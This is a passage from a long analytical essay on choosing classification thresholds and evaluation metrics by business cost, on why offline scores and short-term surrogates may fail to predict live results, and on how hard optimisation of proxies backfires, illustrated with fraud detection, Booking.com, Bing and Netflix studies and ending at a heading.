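Expected maximum profit finds the profit at the best threshold for each possible acceptance rate γ, then averages these profits, weighted by how likely each γ is. To calculate it, the company has to estimate a customer's value, both costs and a range for γ. The measure accounts for uncertainty about γ but treats the other figures as known.

### The churn audit's $50 offer

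Roy's audit shows how much the acceptance rate matters. It uses an IBM dataset of 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company. Roy assumed that failing to flag a customer who leaves costs 24 months of that customer's charges, and that flagging any customer costs $50. The table gives the results for one test set of 1,409 customers.

| Threshold chosen by | Threshold | Total cost | Leavers flagged | F1 |
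|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | $311,496 | 51% | 0.57 |
| Best F1 | 0.38 | $213,283 | 68% | 0.63 |
| Lowest cost | 0.04 | $59,300 | 99% | 0.52 |

In all five random splits of the data, the cheapest threshold was between 0.04 and 0.07. It saved an average of $77,646 per 1,000 customers compared with the threshold with the best F1.

These savings follow almost directly from the assumed costs. The totals imply that a missed leaver costs about $1,600, so a $50 offer that always works is worth sending to anyone with more than about a 3% chance of leaving. Sending the offer to all 1,409 customers, with no model, would cost $70,450 and achieve 93% of the saving in this test set.

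Real offers often fail to keep the customer. Lowering the threshold from 0.38 to 0.04 means making about 609 more offers to reach about 115 more leavers, which saves money only if at least one in six of those leavers stays because of the offer. If 30% stay, the saving in this test set falls from about $109,000 to about $18,000 per 1,000 customers. The true saving would be even smaller, because the assumed loss is revenue, not profit.

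Roy acknowledges that the cheapest threshold flags about 75% of customers, which no company would realistically do, and recommends expected maximum profit as a more principled method. Roy didn't repeat the cost analysis on the other two datasets in the audit. The result still shows that choosing a threshold by F1 can be very expensive when one mistake costs far more than the other, but the dollar figure isn't a forecast for any company.

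### Fewer false alarms at a higher cost

In an older study that used real transactions, *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) built a model for the Spanish bank BBVA using each card's history, such as its average payment and the number of countries where it had been used. They tested it on 1.852 million transactions and first chose the threshold with the highest precision among those that caught at least 89% of frauds.

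The new model raised precision to 0.41, from 0.12 for the bank's existing system, but the total cost went up by more than half. The new model missed only about 500 more frauds, but the average missed fraud was worth €122 instead of €26. The researchers then multiplied each score by the transaction's amount and set a new threshold on the result.

| | False declines | Cost of false declines | Missed frauds | Cost of missed frauds | Total cost |
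|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, threshold set by precision | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, threshold set by score × amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

The second threshold cut precision to 0.22 but saved the bank about €190,000 compared with its existing system. Someone choosing by precision or F1 would have picked the most expensive of the three options.

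This ranking depends on a low estimate of the cost of false declines. Wedge and colleagues assumed that the bank loses a 1.75% fee on half of the payments it wrongly declines. That comes to roughly €1 per false decline and doesn't include the cost of customers who stop using the card. At twice this cost, the high-precision version would have beaten the existing system, and at four times, it would have been the cheapest of all.

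The test also used only cards with at least one fraud. Fraud was far rarer across all 900 million transactions in the bank's data. If the first version wrongly flagged the same share of legitimate payments on every card, its precision would be around 0.4%, not 41%.

### Setting the threshold on test data

scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a worked example from the software library's documentation, shows how to search for the threshold that scores best on a business measure. Its first case uses 1,000 German loan applicants and treats accepting a bad borrower as five times as costly as refusing a good one. The default threshold of 0.5 gave a cost of 232 on the test data, which is worse than refusing everyone, at 175. Searching for a better threshold reduced the cost to 134.

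The search found a threshold of 0.02. If the model's scores were calibrated, the best threshold for costs of 1 and 5 would be 1/6, or about 0.17, so the scores were probably far from calibrated. A search can compensate for poor calibration, but it needs data left out of training. In the same example, a search on the model's own training data gave 0.28, which scikit-learn's documentation describes as a symptom of overfitting.

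The second case uses the same public card data as Probabl's tutorial. Accepting every payment in the test half earned €221,445, an ordinary logistic regression earned €260,787, and adjusting its threshold raised that to €268,847. The payoffs inflate these gains in the same way as those in the U.S. Bank study. Stopping a €100 fraud improves the result by €250, because the payoffs remove the €100 loss, credit another €100 as a gain, and add a €50 bonus. The test half contained only about 246 frauds, and scikit-learn advises confirming such estimates with a live experiment.

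*Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (Pfab and Rothering, 2025) tested how a carefully chosen threshold performs over time in a factory. Cameras there check the soldering on circuit boards and raise many false alarms, which workers must check by hand. The goal was a model that would clear at least 40% of the false alarms while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects.

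They tuned several kinds of model in two ways. The standard way was to maximise the area under the precision–recall curve, then set the threshold with a common statistical rule that weighs both error rates equally. The other was to build the two business targets into both steps. The table gives averages over ten runs for three of the models.

| Model | Tuning | Accuracy | Area under precision–recall curve | Defects let through | False alarms cleared |
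|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Standard | 0.993 | 0.909 | 7.8% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | Business targets | 0.599 | 0.872 | 1.5% | 59.6% |
| Random forest | Standard | 0.983 | 0.842 | 5.7% | 98.3% |
| Random forest | Business targets | 0.898 | 0.799 | 1.0% | 89.7% |
| Balanced random forest | Standard | 0.964 | 0.713 | 5.2% | 96.4% |
| Balanced random forest | Business targets | 0.799 | 0.704 | 0.8% | 79.7% |

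The standard models looked better on the standard measures, but all of them let through too many defects. Much of the difference came from the threshold. With the best possible threshold, both versions of XGBoost could have cleared 92% of the false alarms within the 1% limit. So for that model, the study is better evidence against the standard rule for setting thresholds than against the standard measure for choosing models.

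Only the two random forests tuned to the business targets met both goals on average. Pfab and Rothering then ran them on five later batches from the same factory. The balanced random forest let through 5.3% to 9.4% of defects, and the other let through 10.2% to 15.0%. The original test data was a random sample from the same period as the training data, so testing on it had not revealed this problem. A measure that includes the business goal does not protect against changing conditions. This is the kind of failure Flach and colleagues had in mind when they objected to assuming the best threshold.

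### When a general measure is the better choice

Hand concedes that AUC has merits. Two researchers with the same scores will always get the same AUC, because neither has to guess costs. This matters because doubling one rough estimate changes the ranking in the BBVA results. A company that sells fraud detection could also choose cost assumptions that make its own product look better.

General measures also make it easier to compare companies. AUC doesn't change when fraud becomes more common, as long as the model separates fraud from honest orders equally well, whereas total cost depends on the number of orders and frauds. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) tries to account for costs while keeping results comparable, using a weighted form of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and ranks models by total cost. This measure still requires a cost ratio, and the version that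 allows these comparisons assumes that every mistake of the same kind costs the same, which wasn't true at BBVA.

Researchers who publish a model for many different users can report a curve instead of a single number. Casati, Noël and Yang (2021), in *On the Value of ML Models*, propose one for systems that can pass a doubtful case to a person. A correct decision is worth 1, passing the case on is worth 0, and an error costs ω, so the average value is

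(correct decisions − ω × errors) / all cases.

A calibrated model should act only when its confidence exceeds ω/(1 + ω), where ω is the loss from an error divided by the gain from a correct decision. If an error loses nine times what a correct decision gains, the threshold is 90%. Plotting each model's value against ω lets users compare the models at their own ω. If one model's curve is higher wherever the models are useful, that model is the better choice for every user.

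If one model's ROC curve is above another's at every point, the first model is at least as good however serious each type of error is, and choosing by AUC will correctly select it. But this is uncommon. Hand cites a 1998 study by Provost and colleagues that compared several models on ten datasets and found that only one dataset had a model that was best at every point.

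## From test scores to results in the live business

A model that scores better on stored data should in principle earn the business more money in use. To check, companies run A/B tests, assigning users at random to the old model or the new one and comparing the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be explained by chance is caused by the models. A company that has run many such tests can also check how well scores on stored data predicted the results.

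Most published checks concern recommender systems, which choose the hotels, films or products a visitor sees. These checks apply only partly to fraud detection.

### Booking.com's 23 comparisons

Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019), in *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, reviewed the models in use at the travel site Booking.com, where all three worked. They took models that had already proved their value in an experiment and compared each with a new model meant to replace it. For each pair, they calculated the relative change in an offline metric, which was AUC for classifiers and mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the right item) for models that rank a list. They then compared this with the relative change in a business metric, such as the share of visitors who book, in a randomised experiment.

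Across 23 comparisons involving 46 models, the correlation between the two changes was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27. The data are therefore also compatible with a modest positive relationship, although Data Science Central's *Surprise*, a commentary on the study, takes the result as confirmation that there is little relationship. The comparisons also came from different products, and a 1% rise in AUC may be worth a lot in one product and nothing in another, so pooling them could hide a relationship within each product.

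The study shows that a better offline score didn't reliably bring Booking.com more bookings. Bernardi and colleagues call offline performance "just a health check", and they warn that their findings may not carry over to other companies. Projects that introduced machine learning still tended to bring higher returns than the company's other successful projects, but replacing a good model with one that scored better offline gave disappointing results.

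### Why a better score may change nothing

Bernardi and colleagues offer saturation as one explanation, meaning that the earlier models have already captured most of the available value. A fraud detector can reach this point while its AUC is still rising. If a new model better separates orders with a 0.1% chance of fraud from those with a 0.3% chance, its AUC goes up, but a shop that rejects only orders above a 25% chance still accepts both kinds.

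The remaining gains may also be too small to detect. According to *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024), Airbnb launches a new model for choosing which area to search only if an A/B test finds a significant increase in guests who book and don't cancel. The paper describes even a 0.2% improvement as very hard to achieve. If 5% of visitors book, a standard test needs about 76 million visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small. Some experiments that appear to find no benefit have probably missed a real one, and this noise would weaken any correlation between A/B results and offline scores.

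Another explanation is that a new model often makes the same decisions as the old one. In *Learning to Match*, Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018) give the example of replacing a yes-or-no model that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time. The two models disagree on at most 30% of cases, which happens if the new model corrects every old mistake and all its own mistakes are new. If it makes no new mistakes, they disagree on only 10%.

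Booking.com therefore runs both models and includes a user in the experiment only if the models would treat that user differently. This greatly reduces the sample the test needs. Suppose two fraud detectors disagree on 5% of orders. Averaged over all orders, the effect is a twentieth of its size on those 5%. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a test on every order would need about 400 times as many orders as one limited to the disagreements, if profits vary equally in both. The restricted test makes the gain easier to detect but doesn't increase it, so a 2% improvement on 5% of orders is still 0.1% overall.

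How much accuracy matters also depends on how the business uses the model. Mavridis and colleagues call a model loosely coupled if its accuracy has little effect on its commercial value, because a feature built on it works well enough with a rough prediction. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) describes a news site where a more sophisticated algorithm raised clicks on recommendations by 35%, while changing the size and position of the recommendation box raised them by 100%. A fraud detector is more tightly coupled, since each score leads directly to accepting or refusing an order.

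The offline score may also be wrong because outcomes are known for only some cases. Booking.com, for example, uses a prediction about special requests while all visitors are still browsing, but it can check the prediction only for those who go on to book. The shop has the same problem with declined orders, and a fraud detector is at least as vulnerable to it as a recommender.

### When a better score does harm

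Recommender teams often train on clicks because a click is easy to record and usually comes before a booking. Bernardi and colleagues describe a model that became better at predicting clicks as it learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one a visitor was viewing. Visitors clicked on these hotels, presumably to compare them, but the number of near-identical choices overwhelmed them and fewer booked.

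They also suggest that very accurate predictions can unsettle people, an effect they call the uncanny valley, and give the example of a system that recommended destinations. This is their least well-supported explanation, because a visitor who ignores an accurate suggestion may have already decided. They don't estimate how much of the overall result each explanation accounts for.

A more accurate model can also be slower. When Booking.com deliberately delayed its pages, making visitors wait about 30% longer lowered conversion, the share of visitors who book, by about 0.5%. To separate the effect of delay from that of the predictions, the company splits users into three groups. The first gets the old page, the second waits for the new model's calculation but sees the old page, and the third waits and sees the new result. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the delay, and comparing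 the last two shows the effect of the predictions.

### Where offline metrics do predict results

The main contrary evidence comes from a simulation. In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested 11 recommenders in six artificial worlds, most with 1,000 users and 1,700 items. In one world, users grew fonder of topics they saw often but got bored if they saw too much of one topic in a short time.

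The researchers first tuned each recommender on a random sample of ratings. They measured offline quality by the typical error in predicted ratings and by nDCG, which is higher when a recommender puts the items people like near the top of the list. They then ran each recommender on the simulated users, retraining it as new ratings came in, and recorded the average rating of the items it recommended.

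Both offline metrics predicted this average in all six worlds, though beyond a certain point a higher nDCG made users only slightly happier. There were also exceptions. One neural network, AutoRec, barely beat random recommendations at first but caught up with the best systems once it had data from its own recommendations. In the world where tastes could change, recommending the most popular items worked much better than its offline score implied, because the recommendations made users like those topics more.

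These results and Booking.com's are easier to reconcile than they look. The simulation compared systems that ranged from random guessing to an "oracle" that knew every user's true tastes, while Booking.com compared good models with slightly different ones. A correlation shrinks when the candidates are more alike. If it is *r* over the full range, and the spread of offline scores shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, the new correlation is

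*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

provided the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout. A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.2 when the spread is a tenth as large, and 0.2 lies inside Booking.com's interval. Diminishing returns would push it lower still.

The simulated data also had no selection bias, because Krauth and colleagues sampled the ratings uniformly. The live outcome, a user's rating, was what the recommenders were trained to predict. Booking.com, by contrast, used bookings to judge models that predicted things like clicks or flexible travel dates. Krauth and colleagues accept that success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success with real users, but they consider failure there a strong warning.

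Evidence from live systems fits this account. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) charts gains in both nDCG and bookings across a series of ranking models. The chart covers only models that Airbnb launched, so it leaves out candidates that scored well offline and then failed. Airbnb's first live neural network produced no more bookings than the model it replaced.

*Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compared offline metrics with advertising revenue in A/B tests at two stages of one system. In the matching stage, several methods each propose candidate ads, and in the pre-ranking stage a model narrows them down. The offline metrics generally correlated more strongly with revenue at pre-ranking. The study advises keeping one dominant method when several run side by side, which makes sense because improving a minor one has little effect on what users see.

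A more recent Airbnb study shows a limit of offline testing that better data wouldn't remove. *Recommending Search Filters To Improve Conversions At Airbnb* (2026) describes models that suggest filters, such as a price range, to people searching for a place to stay. The team scored the models offline by the area under the precision–recall curve, then ran A/B tests to see whether the suggestions led to more bookings. Stored searches can show which filters people used before they booked, but not whether someone who wouldn't have used a filter will book because the site suggested it.

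### Live metrics are proxies too

An A/B test measures how a change affects the metric the company chose, over the few weeks it runs. That metric can be misleading in the same ways as an offline one. Jannach and Jugovac describe a Google News recommender that got more clicks by taking them from other parts of the page, so total clicks on the site did not increase. In a mobile game shop, neither views nor downloads reliably predicted sales, partly because some algorithms favoured games with a free trial.

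*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a well-known case from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. A fault in an experiment caused Bing to show some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People searched again because the first results hadn't helped, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked useful by comparison.

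Both metrics mattered to the company. Jannach and Jugovac explain that Bing's executives had made query share, its portion of all searches in the market, a long-term goal. By queries and revenue alone, the fault was a great success and should have been launched, but in the long run users would have moved to another search engine.

Kohavi and colleagues resolved the contradiction by splitting the number of queries in a month into three factors:

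queries = (queries per session) × (sessions per user) × (users).

A session is a burst of searching that ends when the user has been inactive for a while. In an A/B test, random assignment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number doesn't measure quality. Queries per session should usually fall when results improve, since people find what they want sooner. The team therefore made sessions per user the key measure of success, because it rises when people choose to come back. Revenue per user also needed a constraint, or a team could raise it by filling the page with ads.

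Suppose an average user has three sessions a month with two queries each, or six in total. A fault that raises queries per session to 2.2 brings the total to 6.6, an increase of 10%. If users then get frustrated and cut back to 2.5 sessions, the total falls to 5.5, but a short test would show only the earlier increase.

Late chargebacks can distort a live test of the fraud detector in a similar way. Suppose the shop tests accepting the 40% band from the four-band example, which really loses $3,600. If half the chargebacks haven't arrived when the test ends, 40 of the 80 frauds still look like good sales, and the test shows a gain of $1,200.

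*Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, recommends judging experiments by a single metric, possibly a weighted combination of several. This forces a company to decide in advance how much of one goal it would give up for another. The chosen metric may still be a poor one, and *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes finding the right metrics as one of the key challenges for companies that run experiments.

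Few changes move sessions per user enough to detect. Kohavi and colleagues found that running an experiment for longer hardly helped, because the differences between users grew along with the average. Companies therefore look for metrics that respond quickly and still predict the long-term result.

### Testing a stand-in for a long-term result

Medical researchers call such a measure a surrogate. They may want to know whether a drug prolongs life, for example, but have only a year of blood tests. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for when a surrogate is good enough. If *T* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the long-term outcome, the condition is

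P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

This condition means that once we know the surrogate *S*, also knowing which treatment someone received doesn't help us predict the outcome *Y*. The treatment's whole effect on *Y* has to pass through *S*. A strong correlation between *S* and *Y* isn't enough. People who search often may well be Bing's most loyal users, but among people who made the same number of searches, those who got the faulty results were less likely to return.

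Few single metrics meet this condition. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines many short-term outcomes to capture more of the ways a treatment can work. The analyst first uses historical data to build an index, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome from all the short-term ones. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and estimates the long-term effect as the difference between the two groups' averages.

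Suppose the shop wants to know how a new fraud policy affects its yearly profit per customer. In its records, customers who order again within four weeks bring in $120 a year and the rest bring in $20. If the new policy raises the share who reorder that soon from 30% to 33%, the estimated gain is 0.03 × $100, or $3 per customer.

This estimate fails if the policy lets in thieves who use the same stolen card twice. They count as returning customers but cost the shop money, so customers who reorder under the new policy are worth less than those in the records. Adding early disputes to the index would correct some of this error. The method also requires the link between short-term and long-term outcomes to be the same in the experiment as in the historical data. A change in thieves' methods could alter that link.

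Athey and colleagues tested the index on a California job training programme with randomly assigned participants. Employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full nine years of data. Such a check requires a long experiment, because Prentice's condition involves the long-term outcome, which people use a surrogate to avoid waiting for.

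### How shared noise can fake a correlation

A company with many finished experiments can also check a surrogate by plotting each experiment's estimated effect on the short-term metric against its estimated effect on the long-term one. If the points lie along a rising line, the surrogate appears to work.

The appearance may be false, because both estimates come from the same users. If one group happens to contain more keen shoppers, it will have more orders in the first month and more profit over the year, even when the change being tested did nothing. Across experiments, the covariance of the estimates is

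cov(true effects) + cov(errors).

When the true effects are small, the errors dominate. Even if no experiment had any effect, the plot would show a correlation, because customers who order more in a month also tend to spend more in a year.

Noise can even reverse the sign of the correlation between the estimated effects on the surrogate and on the long-term result. Suppose the true effects each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, so that changes which improve the surrogate usually harm the long-term result. If the errors each have a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.6, the estimates have a covariance of −0.5 + 2.4 = 1.9 and a variance of 5, which gives a correlation of +0.38. Running more experiments of the same size would make the company more confident that the correlation is positive, when the true one is negative.

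One remedy is to randomly split each experiment's users into two halves and measure the short-term effect in one and the long-term effect in the other. The errors are then independent, so their covariance is zero on average. Another is to estimate the covariance of the errors from differences between individual users and subtract it. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) develops more refined corrections, based on work on Netflix's experiments.

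### Surrogates at Netflix and Google

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the surrogate index on 200 past A/B tests at Netflix, which included 1,098 versions of the service. They predicted the effect on an outcome at 63 days from the first 14 days of data on that same outcome. The conclusions from the index agreed with those from the full 63 days about 95% of the time.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, for the same reason that accuracy is misleading when fraud is rare. If 90% of the versions had no detectable effect, a method that always predicted "no effect" would be right 90% of the time. A more useful result is that the index identified 65% to 79% of the versions with a significant benefit at 63 days. By deciding early, Netflix would have missed at least a fifth of its successful changes. The two measurements also shared users, so some of their agreement probably came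 from shared noise. In addition, 63 days is short for a subscription that can last for years.

In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Richardson, Zito and colleagues at Google (2023) searched for combinations of short-term metrics that were both sensitive, meaning that they easily detected a change, and good at predicting the long-term metric. On experiments from a large recommender system, they found proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the long-term metric and consistently moved in the same direction.

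A proxy's sensitivity often conflicts with how closely it tracks the long-term metric, and the best balance depends on the size of the test. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) showed that no single proxy is best for every experiment. In a small test, the long-term metric is so noisy that a sensitive but imperfect proxy can lead to better decisions. In a very large test, the company may do better to use the long-term metric itself.

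Both approaches assume that the next change will resemble earlier ones. A surrogate that worked for hundreds of adjustments to a ranking model may fail for a new kind of change, as queries per user did when Bing's results broke. A shop that runs only a few tests a year has too little history to validate a surrogate. It could instead keep a small random group of customers under the old fraud policy for a year after adopting a new one. By then most of the chargebacks will have arrived, and the shop will know how many of the customers it refused have come back.

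## What happens when a proxy is optimised hard

A proxy that works for comparing two fraud models can still mislead a shop that searches hundreds of policies for the highest score, or that rewards its staff on the same measure for years. Neth calls it proxy failure when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. This can happen because the search favours policies that score well through measurement error, because it sacrifices things the proxy doesn't measure, or because other people change their behaviour in response.

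### Picking the best-looking option

Suppose the shop tests 100 changes to its fraud rules. Their true effects on monthly profit, *V*, are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of $1,000. Each test adds an independent error, *X*, with the same distribution, so the shop sees only *U* = *V* + *X*. Among changes that measure *u*, the average true effect is

*u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*)).

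With equal variances, this is half of *u*. On average, the best-looking of the 100 changes appears to earn about $3,550 a month but really earns about $1,770. If the shop had tested only ten changes, the winner would have appeared to earn about $2,180 and really earned about $1,090. Testing more changes finds a better one, but it also widens the gap between apparent and real earnings.

The error comes from choosing the highest result, even though none of the tests is biased. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares this to an auction. If an item is worth $10 to everyone and each bidder's estimate is right on average, the winner is probably someone who overestimated its value.

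Choosing the highest measurement is still the best policy when all the measurements are equally noisy, and the shop only needs to halve its expectations. If some are much noisier than others, this policy can do worse than choosing at random. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time, so choosing the highest estimate loses about $17 on average, while choosing at random loses $5. Shrinking each estimate according to its noise would fix this, but only if the shop knows how noisy each one is.

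Using several proxies at once also helps. If the shop averaged four measures with independent errors of equal size, 80% of the winner's apparent gain would be real instead of 50%. But if half of the error variance is common to all the measures, that share can't exceed two thirds, however many measures the shop averages.

### Errors with heavy tails

The halving rule depends on the errors being normally distributed. Suppose one test in 100 has a logging fault that raises the standard deviation of its error from $1,000 to $20,000.

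| Measured gain | Average true gain |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $4,000 | $1,930 |
| $5,000 | $1,840 |
| $6,000 | $470 |
| $8,000 | $20 |

Up to about $4,000, a higher measurement means a better change. Above that, the higher the measurement, the more likely it is to come from a faulty test, and the changes with the highest measurements are worth almost nothing.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They modelled optimisation as keeping only the options whose proxy exceeds a cut-off, then raising the cut-off without limit. Their results depend on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly than any exponential curve; the logging example resembles such a distribution only over the range in the table. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true value and have sufficiently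 heavier tails, the average true value of the remaining options falls back to what it was without selection. If the errors have tails lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows indefinitely.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but they think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

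The shop can guard against both kinds of selection error by testing the winner again on new customers. A gain that came from a logging fault will usually disappear. The second test has to be independent of the first, so rerunning the same faulty software wouldn't help.

### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

Errors that are independent of the true value can make a search useless, but on average they can't make its result worse than a random choice. A process that moves resources around, however, can do damage even when its measurements are perfect.

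*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of desirable attributes, and the true value rises with each one. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The proxy rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

They proved that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest level. To see why, suppose a missing attribute were above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy, and using them on an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy's value. The proxy therefore wasn't at its maximum.

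Neth gives an example with two attributes, *x* and *y*, which could be happiness and beauty. The true value is *x* + *y*, neither attribute can go below zero, and the resource limit is

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20.

The best possible state has both attributes at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the world starts at (3, 3) and somebody maximises *x* alone, first using what is spare and then taking resources from *y*.

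| *x* (the proxy) | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together. By the end, gaining the last quarter of a unit of *x* has reduced *y* by two units.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value eventually fell below its starting point, whichever two of the four they put in the proxy.

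### When the result is worse than the starting point

If Neth's example starts at (2, 2) instead, the true value rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximising *x* is better than doing nothing. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that optimising a proxy is harmful.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm, which Neth calls Compactness, applies to every level of true value. The set of states that satisfy the resource limit and have at least that value must be closed and bounded, even if we ignore the attributes' lowest levels. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the resource limit or make the true value low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy would eventually push the true value below any chosen level, provided that a missing attribute can fall low enough.

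Neth objects that the condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the missing attribute may not be able to fall that far. The example meets the condition, yet someone starting at (2, 2) ends up better off because *y* cannot fall below zero. It is too strong because it excludes any true value with a lower bound. If we replace *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1, the ranking of states stays the same and maximising *x* does the same harm, but Compactness no longer holds.

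Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true value, at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't give the best result.
- **Actual Balance:** some missing attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing.

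Minimal Balance holds in the example from either starting point. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), because no state with *y* at zero is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). Actual Balance is more useful to an owner, who can ask whether the business would be worse off than it is now if something it doesn't measure fell to zero. Neither condition predicts how soon the harm would begin, and Neth acknowledges that the results concern the long run.

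Adding the missing attributes to the proxy doesn't remove the danger if the proxy misjudges a few states. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) give the example of a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which causes a crash. If a proxy values the other three settings correctly but rates the crash highest, a strong optimiser will choose the crash, even though the proxy is correct for 75% of the states. They prove that if no state is perfect, misjudging a single state can be enough to produce the worst outcome, however many states there are. The proof shows that such a proxy can exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

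Cross and colleagues favour limiting how hard a system optimises, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best. If the proxy is disastrously wrong about one of 1,000 settings, picking at random from the top 100 would select that setting at most 1% of the time. This method gives up some of the gain when the proxy is right.

### A fraud team judged on its fraud rate

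Suppose the shop judges its fraud team only by the share of incoming orders that are fraudulent and accepted. In the four-band example, the team can lower this share each time it refuses another band.

| Orders accepted | Accepted frauds, share of all orders | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.93% | $276,840 |
| Up to the 40% band | 1.33% | $281,040 |
| Up to the 5% band | 0.53% | $284,640 |
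| 0.2% band only | 0.18% | $267,840 |
| Nothing | 0% | $0 |

The first two steps raise profit, which could convince the owner that the target works. The next step loses $16,800, and the last closes the business. The missing attribute is sales to honest customers. Actual Balance holds for any shop that now makes a profit, because a shop with no honest sales makes no profit.

The owner could add a second target, such as the share of orders accepted. That would stop the team from refusing everyone, but the team could meet both targets by requiring a long identity check and leaving customers who give up out of the refusal count. Neth points out more generally that even a set of proxies can miss things nobody measures.

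Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimising a proxy is safe if the optimiser holds constant every attribute the proxy omits and the proxy values the rest correctly. The shop could approximate this by forbidding any policy that turns away more honest customers than the current one. To enforce the limit, it would need to estimate how many of its refusals were mistakes, which it can do by accepting a random sample of suspicious orders.

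### Thieves who gather below the threshold

Thieves adapt to the shop's decisions, which can make a well-calibrated score wrong. Suppose the shop accepts orders with up to a 25% chance of fraud, and one in five orders scored at 20% is fraudulent. If thieves learn to make their orders score 20%, the true share of fraud among those orders could rise above the 25% limit, but their score will stay at 20% until the shop retrains the model.

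Butler and colleagues report this behaviour at Amazon, where people attempting fraud "poke" at the system for holes and their orders tend to collect just below the boundary between passing and investigation. Amazon's FraudFox system combines the scores of several detectors and updates the weight it gives each one as new labels arrive. To respond to the thieves, it gives order *i* an importance of

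β*e*^(−α*D_i*),

where *D_i* is the order's distance from the boundary. If α is 10 and the distance is measured in score, an order 0.02 from the boundary has about 16 times the influence of one 0.3 away. Amazon's engineers try many values of α and β and keep those that give the best trade-offs between the number of investigations and the fraud caught per investigation.

FraudFox can also forget old data. It tracks the uncertainty in each detector's weight, which each new label normally reduces. Setting the forgetting parameter above 2 makes a new label increase that uncertainty instead, so later orders change the weights more.

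Butler and colleagues tested this with two artificial detectors, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, which swapped places partway through. Errors jumped for every version of the system, then stayed high without adaptation and fell fastest with forgetting. The test shows that the system recovers from a sudden change, but the artificial detectors did not react to its decisions as thieves would. Neither this test nor the fall in losses after launch isolates the effect of giving more weight to orders near the boundary.

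*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) simulates an adversary that observes which accounts a regulator freezes, infers the threshold and changes its transactions to stay below it. Against a fixed threshold, the adversary split transactions by a factor of 2.3. Against a policy that gave strong incentives for early detection, it split them by a factor of only 1.2, because further disguise cost more than it gained, and detection got only 1.2% worse. The simulated adversary always chose its best response, so real criminals might adapt less, or in ways the model doesn't include.

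### When tolerance attracts more fraud

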